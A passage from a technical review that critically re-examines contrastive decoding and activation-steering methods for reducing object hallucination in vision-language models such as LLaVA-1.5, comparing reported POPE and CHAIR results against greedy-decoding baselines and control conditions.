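Leng and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. On POPE's random setting with MSCOCO pictures, their method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. In the adversarial setting, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%, but the share of absent objects that the model said were present also rose, from 14.8% to 21.5%. The accuracy gain in that setting came entirely from more correct answers about objects that were present.

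### More "yes" answers and less randomness

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces contrastive decoding's improvement on POPE to two causes that have little to do with hallucination.

The first is a shift towards "yes". The tests used greedy decoding throughout to isolate this shift from the effects of randomness. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the random MSCOCO questions, although "yes" is correct for half of them. Contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already said "yes" too often. Contrastive decoding raised the rate from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

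The shift towards "yes" happens because noise hides objects. When shown the distorted images, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the random MSCOCO questions. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the result towards "yes", whether or not the object is there.

Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that add no information about the picture. One appends an instruction to answer yes if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. These are their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO, with the averages added:

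| Method, greedy decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 85.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.6 |
| Instruction to prefer "yes" | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.8 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 86.8 |

On average, both sham methods did at least as well as the real one. They also had the same weakness on the adversarial GQA questions, where changing borderline answers to "yes" cut accuracy to 76.4%.

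The second cause is the plausibility cut-off, which turns sampling into greedy decoding when the model is confident enough. Sampling is a poor way to answer a yes/no question, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 91.2% will still answer wrongly 8.8% of the time. With two possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the model always gives the more likely answer.

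Yin and colleagues tested this by sampling with the cut-off but without any contrast. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy over the three settings rose from 78.7% to 80.1%, while the full method reached 80.6%. The cut-off thus accounts for about three quarters of the gain on GQA. It accounts for 60% on MSCOCO, where the shift towards "yes" also helps. Their conclusion that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gain is therefore a little strong.

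### A search for the hallucination signal

Yin and colleagues looked only at the model's answers, whereas Bendre, Gupta and colleagues looked inside LLaVA-1.5-7B as it answered 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO pictures (*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, 2026). For each question, they subtracted the score of "no" from the score of "yes", once with the normal input and once with the distorted input. The difference between these two margins is the contrastive shift, which is how far the method pushes the answer towards "yes".

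A method that corrects hallucinations should push false "yes" answers towards "no" and leave true ones alone. Bendre and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding on a model's 257 false and 3,453 true "yes" answers. They measured how often a randomly chosen false answer got a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen true one. The result was 0.523, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5, the score expected by chance. On average, the method pushed both kinds of answer towards "yes", by 3.32 for false answers and 3.60 for true ones, and it pushed 96.5% of the false answers in that direction.

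From layer 8 of 32 onwards, the model's activations contained the information needed for a better correction, since a simple probe could detect from them whether the object was in the picture. But much of that information is also present in the run with the noisy picture, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share.

A null result like this could come from an insensitive test, so Bendre and colleagues also tested an artificial shift built from the probe's estimates. The shift scored 0.885. They calculated that the test would have detected a selective effect 24 times smaller than the shifts that contrastive decoding produces.

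They then replaced the shift with the same constant for every question. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for visual contrastive decoding. They chose that constant on the test questions, so its accuracy is optimistic. The method's own average shift, which nobody tuned for accuracy, is a fairer comparison, and it still reached 86.5%. The shift's variation from question to question, the only part that could reflect the picture, therefore made the results worse.

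The conclusion that the shift carries no information fits visual contrastive decoding better than the two related methods in the same test. Instruction contrastive decoding, which distorts the prompt with a misleading instruction, scored 0.639. Self-introspective decoding, which keeps only the image tokens that seem least important, scored 0.691. Both scores are above chance, though whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in either shift. Self-introspective decoding also beat greedy decoding by 0.4 points. Bendre and colleagues ran this internal analysis on only one model.

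Their caption test covers two newer models as well. It gives the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR_S) for 500 MSCOCO pictures:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

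Visual contrastive decoding includes the cut-off, so the contrast appears to have undone most of the cut-off's benefit. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast on LLaVA-1.5 with random noise with the same mean and spread, CHAIR_S fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Yin and colleagues also found that contrastive decoding made captions worse under greedy decoding, raising CHAIR_S from 21.6% to 25.4%.

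Bendre and colleagues ask researchers to test such methods against greedy decoding and against structureless controls, such as the constant and the random noise. The steering equivalent of the noise is a random-direction control. The constant has no established equivalent, but any steering paper that reports POPE scores could add it with almost no extra work.

### A partial defence

The closest thing to a reply is *CONCOR*, a benchmark from late 2026. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that the cut-off and the shift towards "yes" distort the usual scores, but argue that some forms of contrastive decoding do favour the right objects. They tested this on 2,000 MSCOCO pictures, each with a multiple-choice question listing five objects. In the main version, one object is present and four are absent. They checked whether the contrast, before any cut-off, raised the true object's score more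 than the scores of the false ones.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contrast in visual contrastive decoding favoured the true object for only 41.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. The share was 93.6% for instruction contrastive decoding, 74.7% for self-introspective decoding and 98.3% for AvisC, which builds its distorted input from the model's attention to the image. AvisC raised accuracy to 83.1%. Tripling the strength of the contrast raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% but lowered that of visual contrastive decoding to 63.3%.

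Bendre and colleagues compared shifts between questions, whereas *CONCOR* compares objects within a question, so these results don't directly contradict theirs. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain AvisC's result, because it would add the same constant to every option's score and leave the highest-scoring option unchanged.

An equally simple effect might explain the advantage, though. Suppose the distorted input gives every option half its normal score. The contrast then adds the other half to the normal score, which widens the gaps between options without changing their order. This would favour the true object whenever the model already preferred it. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy under sampling, where a wider gap alone means fewer random mistakes. A greedy baseline would show how much of the gain comes from new information and how much from reduced randomness. The advantage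 also isn't universal, since instruction contrastive decoding favoured the true object in only 5.6% of questions on the 13B version of InstructBLIP.

There is also weak evidence that a contrast can flag invented objects in captions. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared each word's probability with the image and with the image features set to zero. On 50 pictures, words that depended less on the image were more often hallucinated, but this signal scored only 0.588, where 0.5 is chance. The model's uncertainty (its entropy) was a better predictor and needs no second run. The paper presents entropy as the worse of the two because it scored 0.380, but reversing its sign raises that score to 0.620.

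### Which baseline VTI beat

The average accuracy of 79.8% that Liu and colleagues report for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 on POPE must come from sampling, although they state that their unsteered models used beam search, which involves no randomness. Their accuracies in the three settings are 83.49%, 79.98% and 76.03%. Averaging the direct-sampling results of Leng and colleagues over three collections of pictures (MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA) gives exactly the same numbers. The precision and recall figures also match, as do the accuracies for visual contrastive decoding and for unsteered InstructBLIP, but the unsteered Qwen-VL scores don't.

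Greedy scores for the same model are about five points higher:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, as in the VTI paper (sampling) | Three collections | 79.8 |
| Greedy, Yin and colleagues | Three collections | 84.8 |
| Greedy, Yin and colleagues | MSCOCO | 85.5 |
| Greedy, Bendre and colleagues | MSCOCO | 85.5 |
| VTI | MSCOCO, by its description | 86.5 |

Zhao and colleagues measured 85.2% with real beam search and 80.4% with sampling. VTI's gain of 6.7 points shrinks to between one and two when the baseline has no randomness. VTI's score is also slightly below the 86.9% that Bendre and colleagues got from a constant.

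*Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower greedy score: 80.2% over all three collections, despite 85.1% on MSCOCO. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" far more often in its tests than in those of Yin and colleagues, perhaps because the prompt was different. So even greedy baselines can't safely be carried over from one paper to another, and a steering method needs a baseline run with the same prompts it uses.

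The best argument for VTI's directions was that LLaVA-1.5 improved with them on both present and absent objects. The low baseline also weakens this argument, because switching from sampling to greedy decoding improves both too. Based on the accuracies and "yes" rates that Yin and colleagues give for MSCOCO, the switch raises the share of "yes" answers from 73.4% to 76.2% for present objects and lowers it from 9.3% to 5.2% for absent ones.

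With VTI, the model said "yes" to 82.1% of present objects and 9.1% of absent ones. The published results don't settle whether Liu and colleagues ran it on MSCOCO alone, as they describe, or on all three collections. If they used MSCOCO alone, VTI made "yes" more likely for both present and absent objects than greedy decoding did, much like contrastive decoding. If they used all three, the greedy figures are 81.6% and 11.9%, so VTI reduced false affirmations.

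On yes/no questions, beating contrastive decoding is therefore weak evidence that a steering method works. In the VTI comparison, visual contrastive decoding scored 82.3%, and an unmodified model with greedy decoding would have beaten it by 2.5 points. To show that it helps, a steering method has to beat greedy decoding, and preferably also a constant shift towards "yes" or "no".

For captions, beating contrastive decoding proves even less, because in both re-tests it did worse than greedy decoding. On LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding alone lowers CHAIR_S by seven points compared with sampled contrastive decoding. But VTI's caption result doesn't depend on that comparison. Its unsteered CHAIR_S of 51.0% is close to the 50.0% that Bendre and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, and well below their 57.4% for sampling, so here Liu and colleagues probably did use beam search. The drop to 35.8%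 is far too large for a change of decoding rule to explain. (Sampling might also explain why their test of different steering strengths starts from 57.4%.)

### Activation Steering Decoding

Su and colleagues combine steering with contrastive decoding. They still run the model twice and subtract one output from the other, but they steer the two runs in opposite directions instead of distorting the picture.

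To find the direction, they had the model describe 1,000 MSCOCO training pictures and checked each sentence against the list of objects in the picture. If a sentence mentioned an absent object, every token in it counted as hallucinated. The steering vector $v_l$ for layer $l$ is the difference in means, factual tokens minus hallucinated ones. (The printed formula has the two labels the wrong way round, but the description is clear.)

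Before building the method, Su and colleagues checked that the two kinds of token differ. A linear classifier told them apart with 82.5% accuracy in the middle layers. This figure may be too high because they split the data at random by token. Tokens from one sentence share a label and could end up in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise sentences. Labelling whole sentences also means the vector may partly encode a token's position in the caption, because invented objects become more common late in a caption.

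At each step, one run adds $\lambda_+ v_l$ to the activations at every layer, and the other subtracts $\lambda_- v_l$, which pushes the model towards hallucination. The final scores are

$$\text{logit}_{\text{ASD}} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{+} - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{-}$$

A rough calculation shows what the second run adds. For small strengths, steering by $\lambda$ changes the scores by about $\lambda g$, where $g$ is the effect of one unit of steering. Substituting this into the formula gives

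$$\text{logit}_{\text{ASD}} \approx \text{logit} + \big[(1+\alpha)\lambda_+ + \alpha\lambda_-\big]\,g$$

For example, the bracket equals 0.8 when $\alpha = 1$ and the strengths are the best that Su and colleagues found, $\lambda_+ = 0.2$ and $\lambda_- = 0.4$. The method then has roughly the effect of steering at 0.8, but neither run moves the activations by more than 0.4. To this approximation, the contrast adds no new information about the picture.

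The ablations fit this account. Steering alone, with no second run, improved accuracy on MSCOCO by at most 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the full method. At a strength of 0.5, steering alone lowered accuracy on A-OKVQA and GQA by 3 to 3.5 points. The full method tolerated strong negative steering, but positive steering above 0.3 began to do harm. Computing the vector from 1,000 pictures instead of 100 raised the result only from 87.7% to 88.0%.

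Unlike Liu and colleagues, Su and colleagues tested POPE under both sampling and greedy decoding. These are the greedy accuracies:

| Model and pictures | Unsteered | Visual contrastive decoding | Activation Steering Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MSCOCO | 85.1 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, A-OKVQA | 79.0 | 78.9 | 85.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 76.6 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, MSCOCO | 86.4 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
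| Qwen-VL-Chat, A-OKVQA | 85.9 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, GQA | 75.2 | 77.1 | 83.8 |

Contrastive decoding improved LLaVA-1.5's score by three to four points when the baseline used sampling, but not when the baseline used greedy decoding. This result supports the re-tests, and it comes from researchers who were proposing their own contrastive method.

Activation Steering Decoding beats greedy decoding, but its largest gains look like a correction of the models' bias toward answering "yes" or "no". Accuracy and F1 give estimates of how often each model answered "yes". On GQA, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 did so for nearly all present objects and roughly 45% of absent ones. Steering made "yes" less likely for both, lowering the rate for absent objects to about 19%. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite bias on GQA, and steering raised its "yes" rate from about 52% to 75% for present objects and from about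 1% to 7% for absent ones. A constant shift toward one answer could produce much of this effect. The steered LLaVA-1.5 is also less accurate on GQA (83.5%) than the unmodified model was in tests by Yin and colleagues (84.8%).

Qwen-VL-Chat's results on MSCOCO and A-OKVQA are better evidence. The model said "yes" to two to three percentage points more of the objects that were present and to no more of the absent ones, which a constant shift towards "yes" couldn't achieve. But the gains are small, at 1.7 and 1.4 points. The strengths may also fit the test questions too closely. The 88.0% reported for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO is the best result from all the combinations of strengths that Su and colleagues tried on that same test.

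The caption results are stronger evidence for steering. On LLaVA-1.5, steering lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 40.0%, or from 255 to 200 captions out of 500, while recall fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. With visual contrastive decoding, CHAIR_S was 47.8%. Su and colleagues also plotted hallucination against the number of tokens generated. Beyond about 80 tokens, their method hallucinated clearly less than the others at the same length, so shorter captions can't account for the whole drop.

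Su and colleagues also tested general ability. LLaVA-1.5's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, rose from 45.8% to 46.4%, and the other general scores held steady or improved. Generating 100 tokens took only 11.6% longer with the second run, because a graphics card can process both runs at once.

Su and colleagues did not test a random direction, although their design makes that control especially easy. They could add a random vector of the same length as the hallucination vector in one run and subtract it in the other, keeping everything else the same. If CHAIR_S then stayed near 51%, the caption gain would be due to the hallucination vector rather than the two-run procedure.

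## Vectors chosen for each input, and vectors meant to change only hallucination

VTI adds the same vectors to every input. Later researchers object that the right direction depends on the input, because a question about colour may need a different correction from a question about whether an object is present. They also object that a vector computed by corrupting the image affects other behaviour besides hallucination, including how much the model writes.

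### A stored vector for each kind of question

In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) store several vectors and pick one for each question. They steer individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

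They first took two measurements in LLaVA-1.5, using 3,000 examples from the question sets SEED and AMBER. The first compared the outputs of attention heads when the model read the same picture and question with a right answer and then with a wrong one. The heads whose output differed most were mainly in layer 30. The second compared clean pictures with noisy copies, and the largest differences were in layer 31. They conclude that truthfulness and visual perception mostly use different heads.

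This evidence is weak because the two layers are adjacent, near the end of the network, and a head whose output changes a lot doesn't necessarily control the answer. A stronger test would switch off each group of heads in turn and check whether this impairs only one of the two abilities.

They also sorted the questions into four clusters by meaning and found that the differences between right and wrong answers occupied a separate region for each cluster. But SEED and AMBER mix multiple-choice and yes/no questions, so the clusters may partly reflect answer format.

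For each cluster $C_i$, the truthfulness vector is the average difference in head activations between right and wrong answers:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j \in C_i}\big(A_{\text{pos},j} - A_{\text{neg},j}\big)$$

Principal component analysis then removes some noise. The database stores each cluster's vector under the average embedding of the cluster's questions. An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning. For each new question, the method computes an embedding, finds the closest cluster and retrieves that cluster's vector $D_f$.

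A second vector, $D_v$, is the same for all questions. An object detector lists what is in a picture, and the model reads a sentence naming those objects. The model then reads a sentence naming absent objects, paired with a noisy copy of the picture. The difference in activations between the two cases so reflects both the noise and the false sentence. At run time, the method adds $\alpha D_f$ and $\beta D_v$ to the outputs of the $K$ heads where each vector is largest.

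The lookup uses only the text of the question. A caption test gives the same instruction with every picture, so the lookup returns the same vector every time. The method's best result, a fall in CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 30.8%, therefore comes from fixed vectors. The truthfulness vector alone lowered CHAIR_S to 34.2%, and the visual vector alone lowered it to 42.4%. Yin, Chen and colleagues do not report recall or caption lengths for these runs.

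The evidence for the lookup comes from MME, a set of yes/no questions about existence, count, position and colour. Merging the stored vectors into one lowered scores on every type of question. For Qwen-VL, the merged vector did worse on position questions than no steering. Building the database from POPE, which only asks whether objects are present, lowered LLaVA-1.5's colour score from 173 to 153 and its position score from 133 to 123, but left its existence and count scores unchanged. This suggests that a vector for one type of question can work poorly for another.

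The size of the overall gain is less certain. The reported improvement on MME is 94.7 points, from 565.3 to 660.0, but the unsteered model scored 605.0 with greedy decoding, which reduces the gain to 55 points. The gain on POPE also shrinks when compared with greedy decoding. In the ablation on adversarial GQA questions, accuracy was 75.1% without steering and between 81.4% and 81.7% with either vector or both, but Yin, Si and Wang got 80.9% in that setting from the unmodified model with greedy decoding.

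The strengths may also differ between POPE settings. The questions about present objects are the same in all three settings, yet on GQA the steered LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 90.4% of them in the random setting and 86.1% in the other two. With sampling switched off, a single configuration should give the same answers to the same questions.

The gains are small on newer models. CHAIR_S fell from 47.4% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% on InternVL3. If these tests also used 500 pictures, 21 and 10 fewer captions contained hallucinated objects.

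### A vector predicted from the input

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, compute a separate vector for every input. They attach two continuations to a query $X$, one showing the desired behaviour and one the undesired behaviour, and subtract the resulting activations:

$$z_X = h(X^+) - h(X^-)$$

For a request about hacking, the desired continuation treats the activity as harmful. For a medical question, it refers the user to a professional. In real use nobody knows in advance which pair a query needs, so they train a small network $g$ to predict the vector from the activation $h_X$ at the end of the query:

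$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_X \,\|z_X - g(h_X)\|^2$$

The network has two layers and 100 hidden units, and training it for safety takes 10 to 20 seconds. The model then adds $\alpha g(h_X)$ at one layer to the activation of every token it generates.

For the safety test, Parekh and colleagues used 1,531 queries from MM-SafetyBench whose images contain harmful or sensitive phrases as text, and held out 20% of them for testing. LLaVA-1.5 should refuse in nine scenarios and recommend an expert in the legal, financial and health scenarios. The unsafe score below is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 rates as unsafe, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards.

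| Steering | Unsafe score | Recommends an expert | Response quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| Mean of all vectors | 0.161 | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| Mean, harmful-request continuations only | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Learn-to-Steer | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 |
| True vector for each input | 0.094 | 38.2% | 6.49 |

This test includes a random-direction control, which most hallucination papers lack. The random vector achieved almost half of Learn-to-Steer's reduction in unsafe answers, so comparing only with the unsteered model can be misleading. The computed directions still did clearly better than the random one.

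Learn-to-Steer, which predicts a vector for each input, did about as well on harmfulness as the fixed vector from harmful-request continuations (p = 0.75). Its advantage was in recommending experts, but the percentages correspond to about 30 of 76 answers against 21, a gap that could be chance. The examples are more persuasive, because they show that the fixed vector often made the model treat harmless financial questions as dangerous.

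Vectors for the same desired behaviour were very similar to each other, unlike vectors for different behaviours. There were only three kinds of continuation, so a database with three entries might have worked as well as the network. The comparison also does not include a plain safety prompt.

On POPE, the two continuations are the right and the wrong answer. Half of the right answers are "yes" and half are "no", so averaging the vectors cancels most of the difference between "yes" and "no". Averaged over the three settings, the model scored 79.4% with the mean vector, slightly below its 80.5% without steering. It reached 83.6% with Learn-to-Steer.

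However, to predict the right vector, the network has to detect from the activations whether the object is present, so it is in effect a trained probe whose output is fed back into the model. Bendre and colleagues had already found that a probe can detect this from LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. Learn-to-Steer was also trained on 70% of POPE's questions and answers, yet its score is below the 85.5% that others measured for the unmodified model with greedy decoding. The F1 scores can't show whether answers shifted towards "yes" or "no", because nearly all of them equal $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy.

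Steering barely reduced hallucination in captions. CHAIR_S fell from 52.8% to 51.8%, or by five captions out of 500, assuming the labels on the two CHAIR columns are swapped.

### A vector from each picture

VISTA, short for visual information steering with token-logit augmentation, needs neither a database nor a trained network. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, run the prompt once with the picture and once without it, then subtract the activations at the last token. This gives a vector $v^l$ for each layer $l$, which they add at every step of the answer before rescaling the result to its original length:

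$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \lambda v^l, \qquad \tilde h^l \leftarrow \tilde h^l \cdot \frac{\|h^l\|}{\|\tilde h^l\|}$$

VISTA is based on tracking how LLaVA-1.5 ranked words as it described 500 pictures. Words for things in the picture gradually fell in the ranking, while words for invented objects rose. Adding a vector computed from the picture is meant to stop visual information from fading. VISTA also mixes in predictions from the five layers before the last, with a weight of 30%, because content words rank highest in those layers.

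VISTA computes its vector with a subtraction similar to the one in contrastive decoding, but the comparison input omits the image instead of adding noise to it. VISTA also subtracts activations instead of word scores, and does so only once, before the answer begins.

VISTA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 46.4% to 20.4% with greedy decoding and from 49.0% to 17.4% with beam search. It also helped on MiniGPT-4, Shikra and InstructBLIP. Li, Shi and colleagues chose the strengths on 100 separate pictures, so overfitting to the test is less of a concern. Their main caption results don't include recall or length, so part of the drop could come from shorter or less complete captions.

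### One vector from one example

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, claim nearly the opposite, that one vector optimised on one example works across inputs. They call the method OSGA, for one-shot steering with generative anchor. Their first evidence was weak, because a vector from one random picture lowered CHAIR_S only from 53.0% to 51.4%, with a spread of 3.1 points, while separate vectors for each picture lowered it to 47.8%.

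OSGA improves on this by choosing the example and optimising the vector directly. The model describes each candidate picture several times, and the method picks the picture whose captions vary most in how much they hallucinate. In the published example, a good caption describes two giraffes on a hillside, and a bad one adds an ostrich. The vector $v$ then has to make the good caption $y^+$ more likely and the bad one $y^-$ less likely:

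$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_k \log P(y^+_k \mid v) \;-\; \sum_k \log\big(1 - P(y^-_k \mid v)\big) \;+\; \text{penalty}$$

The penalty keeps $v$ close to an anchor. The anchor is the weighted features of the real image minus the weighted features of an image generated from the model's own caption. Shi, Yang and Liu call the process self-supervised, but scoring captions with CHAIR requires human annotations of the objects.

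The method adds the finished vector to all image tokens at one layer. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 53.0% to 28.8% and recall from 81.0% to 77.3%. Ten randomly chosen examples gave a lower average CHAIR_S of 24.6%, but recall dropped to 67.4%. Choosing the example carefully therefore mainly reduced how many real objects the model left out.

The POPE gains are less convincing. The unsteered MSCOCO scores match those in the VTI paper, which come from sampling. OSGA's 86.3% is less than a point above the greedy score of 85.5%. Shi, Yang and Liu acknowledge that gains on yes/no questions are limited and that the optimisation can easily overfit, leaving a model that always answers "yes" or always "no". On the newer Qwen2-VL, POPE accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.0%, and the average of the two CHAIR scores fell from 14.9% to 13.3%.

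LLaVA-1.5's reported average accuracy also rose from 46.3% to 55.7% on GOAT-Bench, a safety test of recognising abuse in memes. The test does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

For captions, there is little reason to think the vector must depend on the question. OSGA uses one vector, and in practice so does the database method. On MME, OSGA gained 56 points over its own baseline and the database method gained 55 over its greedy-decoding baseline, so those results don't show which approach is better either. There is a stronger case for choosing a vector for each input when the desired behaviour changes, as between refusing to help with a crime and sending someone to a doctor. VISTA's vectors differ for another reason, which is that they encode the content of the picture.

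### Separating hallucination from everything else

Zhang and colleagues raise the second objection. Many methods compute a direction by comparing activations for the real picture $V$ with those for a corrupted copy $\tilde V$, given the same text $X$. They write the difference as a sum of two parts:

$$h(V,X) - h(\tilde V,X) = \Delta_{\text{hall}} + \Delta_{\text{non-hall}}$$

The first part relates to hallucination, and the second covers everything else that the corruption changes, such as word choice and when the model stops writing. The equation gives no way to measure the two parts separately. The MESA method is designed to produce a difference in which the first part dominates.

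Image corruption can't be the only cause of the shorter captions. VTI's textual vector involves no image corruption, yet that vector alone shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions slightly more than the visual vector did.

MESA replaces random corruption with a learned change to the visual tokens. It first degrades pictures by masking, blurring, adding noise and shuffling pieces, and removes the picture in another version. For each version, it records the model's predictions for the first token of the answer. These show how the model answers when it can't rely on the picture.

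A small network then learns a perturbation $\delta$ for the visual tokens of the intact picture, with every value clipped to between −1 and 1. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{ind}} \,\|\, P^{(k)}_{\text{hall}}\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{ind}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the prediction with the perturbation, $P^{(k)}_{\text{hall}}$ is the prediction for degraded version $k$, and $P_{\text{orig}}$ is the original prediction. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weights $w_k$ are larger for the degradations that change the prediction most.

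The first term uses the 50 most likely tokens. The second would conflict with it if both covered the same tokens, so it leaves out the top five, which hold about 84.5% of the probability. The perturbation can therefore change the model's top predictions but must leave the less likely ones roughly in place.

Finally, MESA subtracts the perturbed activations from the original ones and takes the first principal component of these differences over many examples. It adds this direction to the activations of every generated token at every layer. The perturbation depends on the image, but the final vectors, like VTI's, are the same for every input.

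Training on the first token seems a weak way to protect the length and style of a whole caption. The model is very unlikely to stop there, so the preservation term has little influence on when it will. The ablation is also puzzling. CHAIR_S fell from 48.8% to 46.4% with only the hallucination term, to 41.6% with only the preservation term, which gives the network no hallucination to imitate, and to 31.0% with both. Unless the labels are swapped, the "hallucination-specific" term reduced hallucination less on its own than the term meant to preserve the model's behavior. A random-direction control would help explain this, but Zhang and colleagues don't include one.

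The caption results are still good. The comparison includes Nullu, which edits a model's weights to remove directions associated with hallucination. All methods in this table used greedy decoding on 1,000 MSCOCO images.

| Model and method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unsteered | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
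| MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL, unsteered | 38.7 | 14.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| VTI | 31.4 | 9.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Nullu | 34.2 | 10.3 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| MESA | 29.0 | 8.2 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

On Qwen-VL, MESA cut hallucination without shortening captions or lowering recall. On LLaVA-1.5, it slightly reduced both caption length and recall. The largest reductions in hallucination were for commonly hallucinated objects such as "chair", "car" and "person".

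On POPE's MSCOCO questions, MESA raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 81.4% to 87.0%. Part of this gain comes from an error in the baseline, since the precision and recall given for the random setting imply an accuracy of about 88.5%, not the stated 85.5%. MESA is still about 1.5 points ahead of the greedy-decoding score that Yin, Si and Wang measured.

### Effects on length, wording and general ability

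VTI shortened captions by 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and 15% on Qwen-VL in these tests. Nullu left the length nearly unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues' plot of word frequency against rank showed that its captions used rare words more often and common words less often. MESA kept word frequencies and the tendency to stop generating close to those of the unsteered model.

However, MESA preserves caption length best with greedy decoding. With five kinds of sampling, it shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 9% to 10%, slightly more than VTI did in its original tests.

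Shorter captions can leave out objects that are in the image. On AMBER's description task, VTI lowered the share of real objects covered from 50.9% to 47.6%, Nullu to 48.2% and MESA only to 50.4%. MESA also had the lowest hallucination rate of the three, at 27.4% compared with 36.4% for the unsteered model.

General ability may suffer more. *Revis* (2026), which presents another steering method, tests VTI on MM-Vet, a benchmark that combines skills such as reading, arithmetic and general knowledge. VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 14.0% to 9.0% for captions of up to 64 tokens, but it also lowered the MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4. The model was evidently stronger than LLaVA-1.5, which scored 38.9 on MM-Vet in the tests by Yin, Chen and colleagues. *Revis* gives an explanation similar to MESA's, that the steering vector overlaps with the model's expectations from text and that removing the overlap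 should reduce the damage.

The losses were smaller in other tests. Yin, Chen and colleagues report that VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 52.8% to 51.5% on ScienceQA and from 43.4% to 42.3% on ViQuAE, which asks about named people and places. Their own method raised the two scores to 62.3% and 56.0%. These gains are surprisingly large for a vector meant to reduce hallucination. The multiple-choice questions in the method's database may have helped the model answer in the expected format.

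MESA's closest thing to a general test is LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers to 60 questions for accuracy and detail. Those grades can't rule out a loss on arithmetic or reading like the one VTI caused.

### VTI and VISTA in later comparisons

Some later VTI scores are reused from earlier work. The CHAIR and POPE figures that Yin, Chen and colleagues report match those of Liu and colleagues exactly. Zhang and colleagues provide the main independent check on the same model and benchmarks.

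In the rerun, VTI's caption results for LLaVA-1.5 were weaker than in the original paper. VTI lowered CHAIR_S by 8.1 points instead of 15.2, and shortened captions by 19% instead of 8%. Recall fell by 2.6 points in the rerun but rose by 1.6 in the original. The original used beam search and 500 pictures, while the rerun used greedy decoding and 1,000. Chance could account for part of the gap in CHAIR_S.

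A different steering strength can't easily explain why captions shortened more while hallucination fell less, because stronger steering shortens captions more but should also reduce hallucination more. The original strengths may also suit beam search and those pictures better than other conditions.

On POPE, the accuracies look consistent. VTI scored 86.5% in the original and 85.8% in the rerun on MSCOCO. Over all three picture collections the rerun averages only 83.8%, which supports the view that Liu and colleagues tested VTI on MSCOCO alone. But the answers behind these accuracies tell a different story:

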